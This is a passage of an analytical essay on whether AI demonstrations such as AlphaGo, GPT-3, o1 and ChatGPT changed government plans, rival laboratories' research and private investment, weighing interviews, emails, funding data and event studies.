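| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Three Chinese agencies publish a five-year robotics plan; military scholars hold a workshop on the match |
| May 2016 | Four agencies publish a three-year AI plan under Internet Plus |
| July 2016 | China names 15 science and technology "megaprojects" for 2030, none of them on AI |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes the first of three reports on AI |
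| February 2017 | China adds AI as the sixteenth megaproject |
| June 2017 | The city of Tianjin announces a $5 billion AI fund |
| July 2017 | The State Council releases the national AI plan |

The plans of April and May 2016 came too soon after the match to owe it much. The May plan needed the agreement of four agencies, including the economic planning commission and the internet regulator, and the agencies probably didn't start from nothing in March and finish in two months.

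The megaprojects are harder to interpret. A megaproject brings large grants and other state support, so the list shows what the leadership was ready to pay for. Four months after the match that had supposedly prompted an immediate rethink, the list included quantum communication and brain science but not AI. Perhaps officials had settled the list before March and could not easily reopen it. By February 2017 they had reopened it for AI alone, which suggests that someone senior had changed their mind. AlphaGo could have started that change, but the American reports of October 2016 came closer in time to the decision.

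Ding gives some reasons to take the American reports seriously. Chinese searches for "artificial intelligence" jumped when the first one came out, and some analysts noticed similarities between the three reports and the plan that the State Council released the following July. In a book comparing national AI strategies, scholars at Tencent, a Chinese internet company, and at a state research institute described China as following the United States and Canada. The largest jump in searches that year came right after AlphaGo's victory, but searches measure public curiosity, while borrowing from a foreign strategy would shape policy directly. AlphaGo may also have influenced the American reports, in which case they passed its influence on to Beijing and are not a competing explanation.

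*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), a brief by specialists who translated the 2017 plan, explains the plan without mentioning AlphaGo. Rogier Creemers placed it in a long tradition of central planning, in which the Communist Party identifies the country's main problem and looks to science and technology to solve it. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster pointed to bureaucratic interests. They thought the science ministry was losing influence and used AI to stay relevant, since the plan tied AI to nearly all of the ministry's other programmes and gave the ministry a new office. The omission is weak evidence that AlphaGo did not matter, because Kania wrote the third part of the brief only two months after describing the match's effect on the army. But these explanations would work just as well if DeepMind had never taken up Go.

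### What the match could have changed

South Korea and China would very likely have produced AI strategies within a year or two even without AlphaGo. Both governments were already paying for AI research and working on plans before March 2016. Other governments were also developing strategies that year. According to SPRi, Japan set up a national AI strategy council in April and the United States published its research strategy in October.

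The match could more easily have changed when governments acted. It almost certainly determined the date of the Korean announcement and may have brought the underlying decision forward by months. China's national plan came sixteen months after the match, which may have sped it up, but the American reports, the ministry's ambitions and the growth of Chinese AI companies could equally have done so. The professors' testimony is evidence that the discussion started early, but nothing in the public record can show when the plan would have appeared without the match.

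Korea is the only case where the government money AlphaGo drew can be estimated. It was at most about 260 billion won over four years, or some $220 million at the exchange rate of the time, and less to the extent that Davos and foreign competition would have raised the budget anyway. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for China, and it would be difficult because the national plan set targets for industry output, not government spending. Tianjin's fund alone was about six times the whole Korean pledge, and the city announced it a month before the national plan.

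AlphaGo clearly influenced rhetoric. Officials, generals and journalists in both countries used the match to explain why AI mattered. This can help programmes get funded, since a finance ministry may find it easier to approve one that the public has heard of. It can also lead governments to present many old projects under new names. Critics of both the Korean fund and the Chinese megaprojects have made this complaint, and Ding cites the cynical view that the megaprojects merely repackage existing programmes.

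The government money of 2016 and 2017 seems to have made little difference to general AI. Korea spent more on brain science than on machine learning and was still trying to catch up a decade later. China has done much better. Financial News puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at under 3 percent. But Triolo and Webster, in the brief by Creemers and colleagues, expected private companies to make China a leader in several uses of AI by 2030 with or without the plan, because they had the data and could pay for the best researchers. State support helped those companies, and AlphaGo's match in Seoul may have prompted some of that support, though the share is impossible to estimate and probably small.

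### The translation machine of 1954

Governments had funded AI after striking demonstrations long before AlphaGo, and in the best-known case they came to regret it. On January 7, 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters at IBM's New York headquarters a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched sentences onto cards, and the machine printed English versions within seconds. The story made the front page of the New York Times. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist who led the project, predicted that machines might translate texts in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

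American military and intelligence agencies were eager to read Soviet scientific papers, and the government spent about $20 million on machine translation over the following decade. The Georgetown group began receiving federal money in 1956. Soviet scientists heard about the demonstration and began similar work.

As with AlphaGo, it is hard to tell what would have happened without the demonstration. The mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed machine translation in a widely read memorandum in 1949, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had employed a full-time researcher on it since 1951, and specialists had held a conference there in 1952. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 gave the agencies another reason to care about Soviet science. Some of the $20 million would have come without the demonstration. But Dostert had wanted a public demonstration partly to attract funds, and it did.

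The translation machine had a vocabulary of only 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the team had chosen the sentences to suit them. This was not fraud, and the organisers were open about how small the vocabulary was. But the sponsors mistakenly treated success on a few dozen selected sentences as evidence about ordinary Russian prose, where words have several meanings and the right one often depends on knowledge of the subject. In terms of the threshold model, the demonstration raised their estimate of the chance of success much more than it should have. AlphaGo's match was a fairer test, because Lee Sedol chose his own moves and was trying to win. It still tested only Go, however, and a general who concluded from it that AI could soon command troops was also generalising too far from a narrow test.

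By 1964 the sponsors had doubts and appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. *Language and Machines*, its 1966 report, found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. There was also no shortage of human translators, so machine translation would have been less valuable than the sponsors had assumed. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. It also printed recent output from several systems, produced after twelve years and $20 million of work, and remarked that this was harder to read than the 1954 samples, which the Georgetown team had picked for the press.

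ALPAC recommended continued support for research on language and computers, and for tools to help human translators, but the sponsors paid more attention to the negative findings. American funding for machine translation collapsed, and the field took about a decade to recover. The demonstration may have sped up the early research, but it may also have made the later cuts deeper, because the sponsors had expected a working translator rather than a long programme of basic science.

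## What rival laboratories did after GPT-3

A rival laboratory can respond to a demonstration faster than a government can, because it already has engineers and computers and only has to decide to use them differently. The best evidence about such decisions concerns GPT-3, because a researcher asked people in the field about the response to it only two years later.

Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours in 2022 on Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. The study covers nine language models, including GPT-3, and traces how other developers came to build something similar. Cottier interviewed or emailed about 30 experts, of whom roughly 17 had worked on large language models and the rest on AI policy. He warned that many of the study's conclusions rest on argument and intuition rather than hard evidence.

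### What the rivals were missing

Two of OpenAI's strongest rivals in 2020 were Google's AI laboratories and DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned but ran separately. Both already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3. According to Cottier, they had not yet grasped how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve as they grow. After they learned of GPT-3's success, DeepMind built the large models Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google built PaLM. Cottier doubted that anything else OpenAI published about GPT-3 made much difference to them.

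For poorer groups, knowing that GPT-3 worked was not enough. Cottier estimated that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, or about $49 million including failed attempts and preliminary experiments. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to copy GPT-3 but never got enough chips. Meta succeeded in May 2022, two years after OpenAI's paper. Learning the technique would have helped these groups more. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have saved two months on its largest model and Meta two weeks on its copy.

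GPT-3 mattered most as a signal to the laboratories that had the money to act on it. Some of what they learned from it had already been published. In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI published its "scaling laws", which describe how a language model's errors fall as its builders add data, computing power and parameters. A rival could have worked out from these that a model of GPT-3's size was worth building. GPT-3 showed that the lower error rate also brought useful new abilities.

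Cottier also ranked the factors that made it easier or more likely for others to build similar models but were not strictly necessary. Publicity about GPT-3's capabilities ranked first, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training large models. Cottier used "hype" to mean attention combined with the belief that something is promising, for example that it is worth copying. In the threshold model, only the belief can change a decision to invest, by raising p or V.

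Cottier's ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement. It is also in tension with Cottier's remark that it was very uncertain whether the hype had strongly influenced any particular leading developer's research decisions.

### When people noticed

OpenAI tried to keep GPT-3 fairly quiet. A senior member of its staff told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had held the paper back for months, partly out of concern about speeding up progress towards general AI. The staff tried to avoid hype in the paper, which discussed the model's weaknesses, and OpenAI skipped the blog post that usually accompanied its major results.

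GPT-3 drew little public attention for about six weeks. From the paper's release on May 28, 2020 until July 11, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their eventual peak. Then outsiders with access to the model began posting examples on Twitter, and searches peaked in the week of July 19. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets that mentioned GPT-3 between July 12 and July 22, and found that the number rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours. The most popular tweets showed the model writing working computer code.

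The tweets added almost no technical information to the GPT-3 paper, so the surge in attention came from seeing the model work. It is less clear that the surge affected rival laboratories. Their researchers read papers as part of their job and could have learned what they needed from this one when it was published in May. Investors and senior executives were much more likely to learn about GPT-3 from Twitter.

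### Eleven months early

To judge how much difference GPT-3 made, Cottier first estimated when experts would have expected a model like it, if asked just before its release. He combined three estimates to get this date.

| Method | Expected arrival after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in computing power used for training | 25 months | 30% |
| Upper range of the same growth | 2 months | 50% |
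| One researcher's opinion | 12 months | 20% |

For the first estimate, Cottier extended five trend lines through data from the research group Epoch to see when each would reach the roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations used to train GPT-3. The resulting dates ranged from 9 to 75 months after GPT-3's release, with a weighted average of 25 months. But the trend lines describe typical notable systems, and GPT-3 was among the most expensive of its day. Cottier tried to correct for this in the second estimate. Models trained with ten times as much computing power as the trend predicts are fairly common, so he looked for the date when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's total, which was late July 2020, only two months after the paper. Cottier considered this method less rigorous but more relevant to the actual question, and gave it half the weight.

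The third estimate comes from an unnamed researcher at an AI safety laboratory who had trained large language models and thought GPT-3 "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier". Cottier gave this estimate the least weight because it was one person's offhand remark and was not directly about when anyone expected GPT-3.

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months, with a 90 percent interval of 5 to 17. The interval looks too narrow, since both trend-based estimates, 2 months and 25 months, lie outside it. Each of the three estimates had a margin of ten months either way, and combining them as though their errors were independent cut the margin to six. Cottier acknowledged that the errors are not independent, because the first two estimates use the same data, and that the interval should probably be wider. The average also depends quite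 a lot on the 75-month trend line, which Cottier considered very noisy. Without it, the first estimate falls to about 19 months and the average to about 9.

GPT-3 seems to have come between two months and two years early. Cottier thought the most likely reason was that OpenAI was willing to spend more on computing than others.

### Six months at DeepMind and Google

Cottier estimated that knowledge of GPT-3 brought forward work on larger language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. To get this estimate, Cottier started from the 11 months by which GPT-3 was early and adjusted that figure based on what people in the field said. Cottier lowered it partly because leading developers' interest in such models had been growing since 2018, and widened the interval because Cottier had "almost no knowledge" of what the two laboratories had been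 planning.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind and the last author of the Gopher paper, gave the most direct account. Irving told Cottier that colleagues began scaling up language models for AI safety research soon after he joined from OpenAI in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. Turc said Google clearly had the resources to build such a model before OpenAI did, but might not have made it a priority.

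These accounts are consistent with the unnamed researcher's guess of about a year. Some specialists at both companies already believed in large language models and had little to learn from GPT-3. Their managers, who decided which projects got thousands of chips, may have needed more persuading. Each company may therefore have had a perception gap between its specialists and its managers, and one would expect an organisational push when that gap closed.

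This testimony is still weak evidence for a specific number. None of the three witnesses described a particular decision to assign more staff or chips. The unnamed researcher's guess also counts twice, because Cottier had already used it, with a small weight, in the 11-month estimate, and it then serves as support for the six-month estimate.

Cottier also could not tell whether rival laboratories had responded to what insiders already knew, to the paper, or to the publicity in July. Irving did not specify which of these he meant by "GPT-3". Developers at leading laboratories had told Cottier that information sometimes leaks from one laboratory to another, so DeepMind or Google may have known about GPT-3 before May 2020. In that case, OpenAI's efforts to play down the paper would have affected its closest rivals less than everyone else.

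The dates are consistent with GPT-3 having had a modest effect on rival laboratories. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, about six months after the GPT-3 paper, which is enough time for a laboratory to expand work already under way. DeepMind then kept Gopher private for a year. The first comparable model announced publicly was HyperClova, from the South Korean company Naver, in May 2021. Because a laboratory can finish a model long before announcing it, as DeepMind did with Gopher, the year without announcements between GPT-3 and HyperClova is weak evidence for Cottier's inference that other projects had started only after GPT-3.

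Even if the six-month estimate is right, it does not mean that general AI arrived six months sooner. OpenAI was ahead, and helping its followers catch up does not by itself speed up the next advance, though it can if the followers discover something that OpenAI also uses. DeepMind's Chinchilla project, for example, found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which Cottier estimated cut the computing cost of matching GPT-3 to about a third. DeepMind published the result in 2022, so every developer could use it. If GPT-3 led DeepMind to find it earlier, the whole field gained some time, but nobody knows how much.

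### Microsoft's billion dollars

People interviewed two years after a decision may misremember why they made it, so an email from the time is better evidence. Such an email exists for a decision that helped create GPT-3.

On June 12, 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its co-founder Bill Gates. The exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). Scott admitted he had been "highly dismissive" while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain competed over "the most impressive game-playing stunt". AlphaGo's match in Seoul three years earlier had not impressed him, though it had impressed Chinese generals.

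Scott's view changed when the laboratories used the infrastructure they had built for games to train language models that Microsoft could not easily reproduce. Google had published the design of one such model, BERT, but Microsoft still needed about six months to train the large version because its computers were not up to the task. Meanwhile, Google had put such models into its products. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had risen by ten percentage points, and Gmail's automatic completion was, in Scott's words, getting "scarily good". He was now "very, very worried" and thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

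Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain "why I want us to do this", meaning invest heavily in OpenAI. Scott and Hood then asked Microsoft's board for $1 billion in a confidential memo. GeekWire, a technology news site, described the memo when it came up in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Scott wrote that Google had pulled ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. The board agreed, and Microsoft and OpenAI announced the deal in July 2019. Within six months they had built a supercomputer together, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

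Google's success with language models therefore helped pay for GPT-3, which later gave Google's sister laboratory an organisational push. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, but this is open to some doubt because it is only three months after the deal. If training finished later, OpenAI held the paper back for less time than Cottier thought.

Microsoft turned down chances to spend more on OpenAI before a rival's working language models led it to do so. In 2017 Sam Altman, who later became OpenAI's chief executive, asked Nadella for a huge amount of computing power to train a system that would beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Altman predicted that it would be the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI. GeekWire found in court records that Microsoft's cloud executives had rejected the project as far too expensive. Nadella also had doubts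 about OpenAI. "I can't tell what research they are doing", he wrote in an email quoted by TechCentral.ie.

This is stronger evidence of a change in investment than any available for AlphaGo, because the person who made the decision wrote down the reason at the time. But it is not a clear example of a demonstration effect. Microsoft had no reason to doubt that BERT worked, and it learned partly from Google's products and partly from its own struggle to train a model whose design it already knew. In the threshold model, Google's progress mainly raised V by showing what Microsoft could lose if it fell further behind. Microsoft responded to a rival's lead by spending more, unlike most students who learned they were behind in the puzzle race.

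There were other reasons for the deal. OpenAI had set up a company that could pay investors a return, and Microsoft wanted a demanding customer to help it improve its cloud service. Nadella testified that he and Scott also thought OpenAI's research on language models was more promising than other approaches. Scott was arguing for a deal and had reason to stress Google's lead, but he admitted a mistake in front of Gates, which suggests that his worry was real. The public record is selective, since much of Scott's email is blacked out and Musk's lawyers chose many of the other documents to support his claims.

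Microsoft might well have put the money into language models even without OpenAI. According to Satya Nadella's testimony, reported by GeekWire, Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to "just do our own". Kevin Scott warned the board that this would be slow and risky because Microsoft lacked experienced people. If Scott was right, choosing OpenAI mainly meant that the money produced a very large model sooner.

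### OpenAI's o1

Rival laboratories learned from the GPT-3 paper both that the approach worked and much of how to do it. OpenAI disclosed much less about how it made o1, which it announced on September 12, 2024. o1 was a "reasoning model", a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the system card, OpenAI's document on the model's abilities and safety, described large-scale reinforcement learning on these chains. OpenAI also said in the announcement, quoted in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), that o1 "consistently improves" with more of this training and with more time to think.

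Rivals knew that the approach worked, what kind of training it used and that more computing power would improve the results. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or how it rewarded good answers, and it hid the model's full chains of thought from users.

Chinese companies caught up with o1 within months. Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the Kimi chatbot, released a mathematical reasoning model in November 2024, a model that could reason about images in December, and Kimi k1.5 in January 2025, according to the investment platform Longport. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, the same month. Both companies reported matching o1 on major tests.

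Moonshot's researchers came closest to acknowledging a demonstration effect. In their report on k1.5, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) cite o1 when they adopt reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and remark that earlier published work had not produced competitive results. Anyone relying on the published research therefore had reason to doubt the approach until o1 appeared. The researchers could not learn from o1 which method to use, but they found they did not need several complicated ones, including tree search, which explores many possible lines of reasoning, and separate models that grade each step.

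In late 2024, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told reporters that the change of direction had not made training larger models on more text obsolete. He said this approach could still bring gains for another half to a full generation of models, according to KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*.

DeepSeek had a head start because its researchers had published the training method they later used for R1, group relative policy optimization, in early 2024, months before o1. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes it, the model writes 16 answers to a question, and a program checks each one against the correct result. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. In an experimental version of R1, this method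 alone raised the share of correct answers on a difficult American school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

The first version of DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1*, in January 2025, credited o1 with being the first to improve answers by lengthening the chain of thought, but said that how to do this effectively was an open question. A later revision of *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024), a paper on a smaller open model, makes the same two points. DeepSeek's researchers later rewrote their introduction, which now presents the work as a way to avoid relying on reasoning examples written by people and does not mention o1. Both accounts may be true, but the change shows why a paper's introduction is poor evidence of what prompted the work. Researchers write introductions to explain why a result matters, and they have some interest in appearing original. They rarely mention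 when a project began or when it was given more chips.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math is better evidence of what would have happened without o1. It combined reinforcement learning with computer-generated mathematics problems and models that scored the answers, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* places it in the same line of work as o1 and R1. Alibaba's researchers published it within about a week of o1's announcement, so they must have done almost all the work beforehand.

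At least two Chinese companies were therefore already using reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning when o1 appeared. The experiments were also cheap by the standards of a frontier lab, so in the threshold model they were worth trying even with a low chance of success. The release of o1 probably made rivals willing to take the approach further, since they now knew that it kept improving with more computing power. But DeepSeek could have learned this from its own results as it extended its training runs, so o1 may have saved it some months but is unlikely to have saved it years.

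The number of models that followed o1 is also a poor measure of the signal, because some developers had more to work from than the news that the technique worked. By November 2024, some groups trying to reproduce o1 were training their own models on its answers. This shortcut, called distillation, passes on some of a model's abilities without its developer's help. DeepSeek made copying much easier in January 2025, when it published R1's method and weights and unsettled technology investors. Moxin's developers, for example, drew on DeepSeek's technique, using similar reinforcement learning and a collection of 220,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by R1.

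## What investors, companies and researchers did after ChatGPT

ChatGPT is the best available test of a demonstration effect because, before its release in November 2022, any bank, venture capital firm or rival laboratory could already have paid OpenAI to try a closely related model. Much of what changed that winter was who had seen such a model. Sam Altman announced a million users within five days of the release, and a widely cited estimate puts the number at 100 million after two months.

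People disagree about how much the model itself had improved. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than its predecessors. But additional training on people's ratings made a large difference to users. In tests that OpenAI published in early 2022, people preferred the answers of a small model with this training to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT had more of this training, using conversations. It was a great advance over the models available in 2020 but a modest one over those OpenAI offered earlier in 2022.

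The disagreement matters because a better product can attract money even if nobody's beliefs about AI change. The more ChatGPT improved on earlier models, the less of the response one can attribute to changed beliefs alone.

### Investment before and after

Private investment in AI companies fell from $113 billion in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, to $104 billion in 2023, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Capital spending by hyperscalers, the largest data-centre companies, also dipped in 2023, as shown in the investment company Vanguard's chart *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

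| Year | Private investment in AI companies (billions) | Hyperscalers' capital spending (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $145.4 | $131 |
| 2022 | $113.0 | $159 |
| 2023 | $104.3 | $154 |
| 2024 | $151.5 | $241 |
| 2025 | $344.7 | $416 |
| 2026 | not yet available | $777 (partly forecast) |

The two columns should not be added together, since AI companies spend much of what they raise on renting the hyperscalers' computers.

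Spending has since grown. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The four companies plan to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year.

In these figures, the apparent effect of ChatGPT depends on which years are compared. Private investment in 2025 was three times that of 2022, which looks like a very large positive effect, but investment fell from 2022 to 2023, which looks like a negative one. The 2022 total is also uncertain. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) puts it at about $93.5 billion, and the gap between that and the other published figure for 2022 is more than twice the fall from 2022 to 2023.

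Higher interest rates explain part of the dip. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5 percent by mid-2023, which made safe investments more attractive relative to start-ups. AI funding might have fallen much further without ChatGPT. Data from Carta, which manages share records for start-ups, fit this explanation. Among its customers, AI companies raised $754 million in Series A rounds (usually a start-up's first large round) in the first quarter of 2023, up 58 percent from the quarter before, while other companies raised 54 percent less. AI's share of the money rose from 10 to 27 percent. If funding for the other companies had stayed level, AI's share would have risen only to about 14 percent, so most of the increase came from the fall in other companies' funding.

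The dip in capital spending is also hard to interpret because the totals cover whole companies. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and it was cutting back its spending on those after building many during the pandemic. Spending on data centres may have risen even as the total fell.

ChatGPT's effect is also hard to separate from that of GPT-4, a much more capable model that OpenAI released on March 14, 2023, only fifteen weeks later. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* finds that capital spending at five companies has grown by 70 percent a year since then. Epoch fitted that trend to data from after the second quarter of 2023, when both systems were already out, so the trend can't show how much each contributed. John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that growth had been particularly strong since ChatGPT's launch, when "AI fever took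 hold", but the timing fits GPT-4 equally well.

Capital spending had also been growing before either release, from $97 billion in 2020 to $159 billion in 2022, or about 28 percent a year. At that rate, it would have reached about $260 billion in 2024, more than the companies actually spent, and about $430 billion in 2026, some $300 billion less than they now plan. Two pandemic years are a poor basis for a forecast, but spending did not exceed this one until 2025. By then, models had improved a great deal and customers were paying for them, which gave companies other reasons to spend more. OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of about $25 billion by early 2026, according to Stanford HAI.

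A few large deals also strongly affect the private totals. OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025 was 12 percent of that year's private investment worldwide. The apparent trend can change if a deal closes in January instead of December.

Economists often try to deal with such problems by comparing groups that an event should affect strongly with groups it should affect less. The comparison is convincing only if the groups were moving in parallel before the event. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) made this comparison in four sets of annual data, using November 2022 as the event date. In three, the groups had already been diverging. The fourth, on employment growth, passed the test for parallel trends but showed no change after ChatGPT's release.

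### What share prices recorded

Using daily share prices avoids some of these problems, because interest rates and earlier growth matter much less over two weeks than over two years. An event study first estimates how a share would have moved without the event. If a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market, and the market rises by 1 percent, the share's expected rise is 1.2 percent. If it rises by 2 percent, the extra 0.8 percentage points are its abnormal return. Researchers add up each share's abnormal returns over a short window around the event and check whether the companies that should have gained did better than the rest.

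In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) applied this method to ChatGPT. They had a language model judge which of 19,265 work tasks people could do more effectively with ChatGPT, and used the answers to calculate how exposed each of 923 occupations was. With data from online résumés, they estimated the exposure of 2,518 American public companies. The average exposure was 35 percent. IBM and the accounting software maker Intuit were among the most exposed large companies, and McDonald's and Walmart were among the least.

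Eisfeldt and colleagues compared the shares of the fifth of companies most exposed to generative AI with those of the least exposed fifth from November 30 to December 14, 2022. The most exposed companies' shares gained 0.45 percentage points more per day, or almost 5 percent more over the two weeks. The daily gap was 0.44 points after adjusting for the movement of the whole market, and 0.35 points after also adjusting for company size and other common influences on share prices. There was no significant gap just before or after the two weeks, and the gain did not reverse over the following three months. Leaving out technology companies made little difference.

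The result is good evidence that investors learned something from ChatGPT. If they had already understood what OpenAI's earlier models meant for office work, prices would have had no reason to move. Even professional investors with a lot of money at stake therefore had a perception gap, and the free ChatGPT website closed part of it within days.

The result covers only two weeks, and other news was also moving prices. Eisfeldt and colleagues weighted each company by its market value, so one large company could affect the result. Tesla, which they list among the least exposed, fell by more than a tenth in those two weeks, as investors worried about demand in China and Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. The gap also appears when they compare companies within the same industry, which makes it unlikely that cases like Tesla's explain all of it.

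Event studies work only when the event surprises investors. Shares of exposed companies did well again before the release of GPT-4, but Eisfeldt and colleagues could not repeat the analysis because the model's existence was widely known and investors had been adjusting their expectations for weeks. ChatGPT's release is therefore easier to study than more important releases that investors saw coming.

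Later releases have moved share prices too. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases of frontier models by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. It ranks companies by how closely their shares had recently followed the growth of AI use. From the day of a release to five trading days later, the shares at the top of the ranking gained 1.7 percent more than those at the bottom, or 0.9 percent after adjusting for other influences. The gap was smaller for less advanced models. Investors evidently still learn something from a new frontier model, even though they now expect one every few months.

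However, share prices reflect investors' expectations, not how much research is being done. A company receives no money from a rise in its share price unless it sells new shares. The companies that gained in the study by Eisfeldt and colleagues were also mostly ones that might save on wages by using AI, and few were building it. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that employers advertised fewer jobs in exposed occupations after ChatGPT, which is consistent with investors having expected savings.

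The rise in Nvidia's share price is more relevant to AI development, since Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models. Its shares gained 150 percent in the months after ChatGPT, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Investors must have expected AI companies to buy far more chips, and they were right. But like the annual figures, this gain can't be attributed to ChatGPT alone, because the period also includes the release of GPT-4 and Nvidia's own financial results.

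### Start-ups and venture capital

*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared venture capital firms by how much they had invested in industries and states where generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) could do much of the work. After ChatGPT, the firms with the most exposure made 7 percent more initial investments, but the average investment was 12 percent smaller. The total amount they invested fell slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

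The firms spread about the same amount of money over more companies, probably because a start-up with AI tools needs fewer employees. This counts against the view that ChatGPT led investors to spend more. However, the study compares more exposed markets with less exposed ones, so it would miss any increase that was the same in both. It also provides little evidence about the few very large funding rounds that pay for frontier models.

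*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found that 20 percent more new companies appeared in industries with high exposure to generative AI than in others. The difference became statistically significant in the first quarter of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, and then grew. A rising share of the new companies sold AI products instead of only using AI in their own work. The paper dates the start of the change to August 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, so it does not attribute all of the change to ChatGPT.

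Bena and colleagues based their measure of exposure on what people asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in December 2024. If start-ups are heavy users of Claude, industries with many new start-ups might look exposed for that reason alone. Bena and colleagues note that their ranking of industries is close to two rankings made in other ways, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

Both studies also mix the effect of seeing ChatGPT with the effect of using it. A founder who gets a chatbot to write code and advertisements can start a company more cheaply. In the threshold model, the tool lowers c directly, whatever the founder believes about the future of AI. A founder who saw ChatGPT and decided to build a rival is a better example of a demonstration effect, but neither study counts such founders separately.

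### Google and Microsoft

Google already knew most of what ChatGPT showed was possible. It had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, and had let small groups of the public try a restricted version since August 2022. It had also trained PaLM, a language model three times the size of GPT-3. Google held back mostly because of the risk to its reputation. CNBC reported that two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google executives told a staff meeting that people trust its search engine to be right, so the company had to be more careful than a start-up.

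In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected several teams to work on AI products. Pichai later said he had not issued a code red himself. In January the newspaper reported that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had returned to review the company's AI strategy. It also reported that Google planned to show more than 20 new products that year and had created a faster route through its fairness reviews.

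Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. An advertisement for it contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April, Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind.

The reports describe staff moving between projects and products coming out sooner, which is stronger evidence than a rise in a share price. ChatGPT probably did not change Google's estimate of p, but it changed its estimate of V, or more exactly of what Google would lose by waiting, since a popular chatbot could take users from its search engine. The effect on general AI is less certain. Rushing to finish a chatbot does not necessarily produce research that improves the next model, though the merger of Google's laboratories put more researchers and chips behind a single project, the Gemini models. Outsiders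 cannot tell whether Google would have merged the laboratories anyway.

Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI on January 23, 2023, less than eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, but the deal was well under way before the release. The Information, a technology news site, had reported in October 2022 that the two companies were in advanced talks about more funding. Press reports put the new investment at $10 billion over several years. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had invested again in 2021.

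Microsoft had also seen a model better than ChatGPT. The head of its search engine, Bing, later wrote that OpenAI had shared its next model with the company in the summer of 2022. Bill Gates recalled watching that model, GPT-4, correctly answer 59 of 60 biology exam questions in September. This private demonstration probably mattered more than ChatGPT to the people who decided on the investment. ChatGPT's popularity may have increased the sum or sped up the deal, and it surely helped Microsoft explain the deal to shareholders.

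The public launch had more effect on Microsoft's products. Microsoft presented a version of Bing with a chatbot on February 7, the day after Google announced Bard. Nadella told The Verge that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance", referring to Google. By then, each company could cite the other as a reason to move faster, without relying on the example of ChatGPT.

### How press and executives built the excitement

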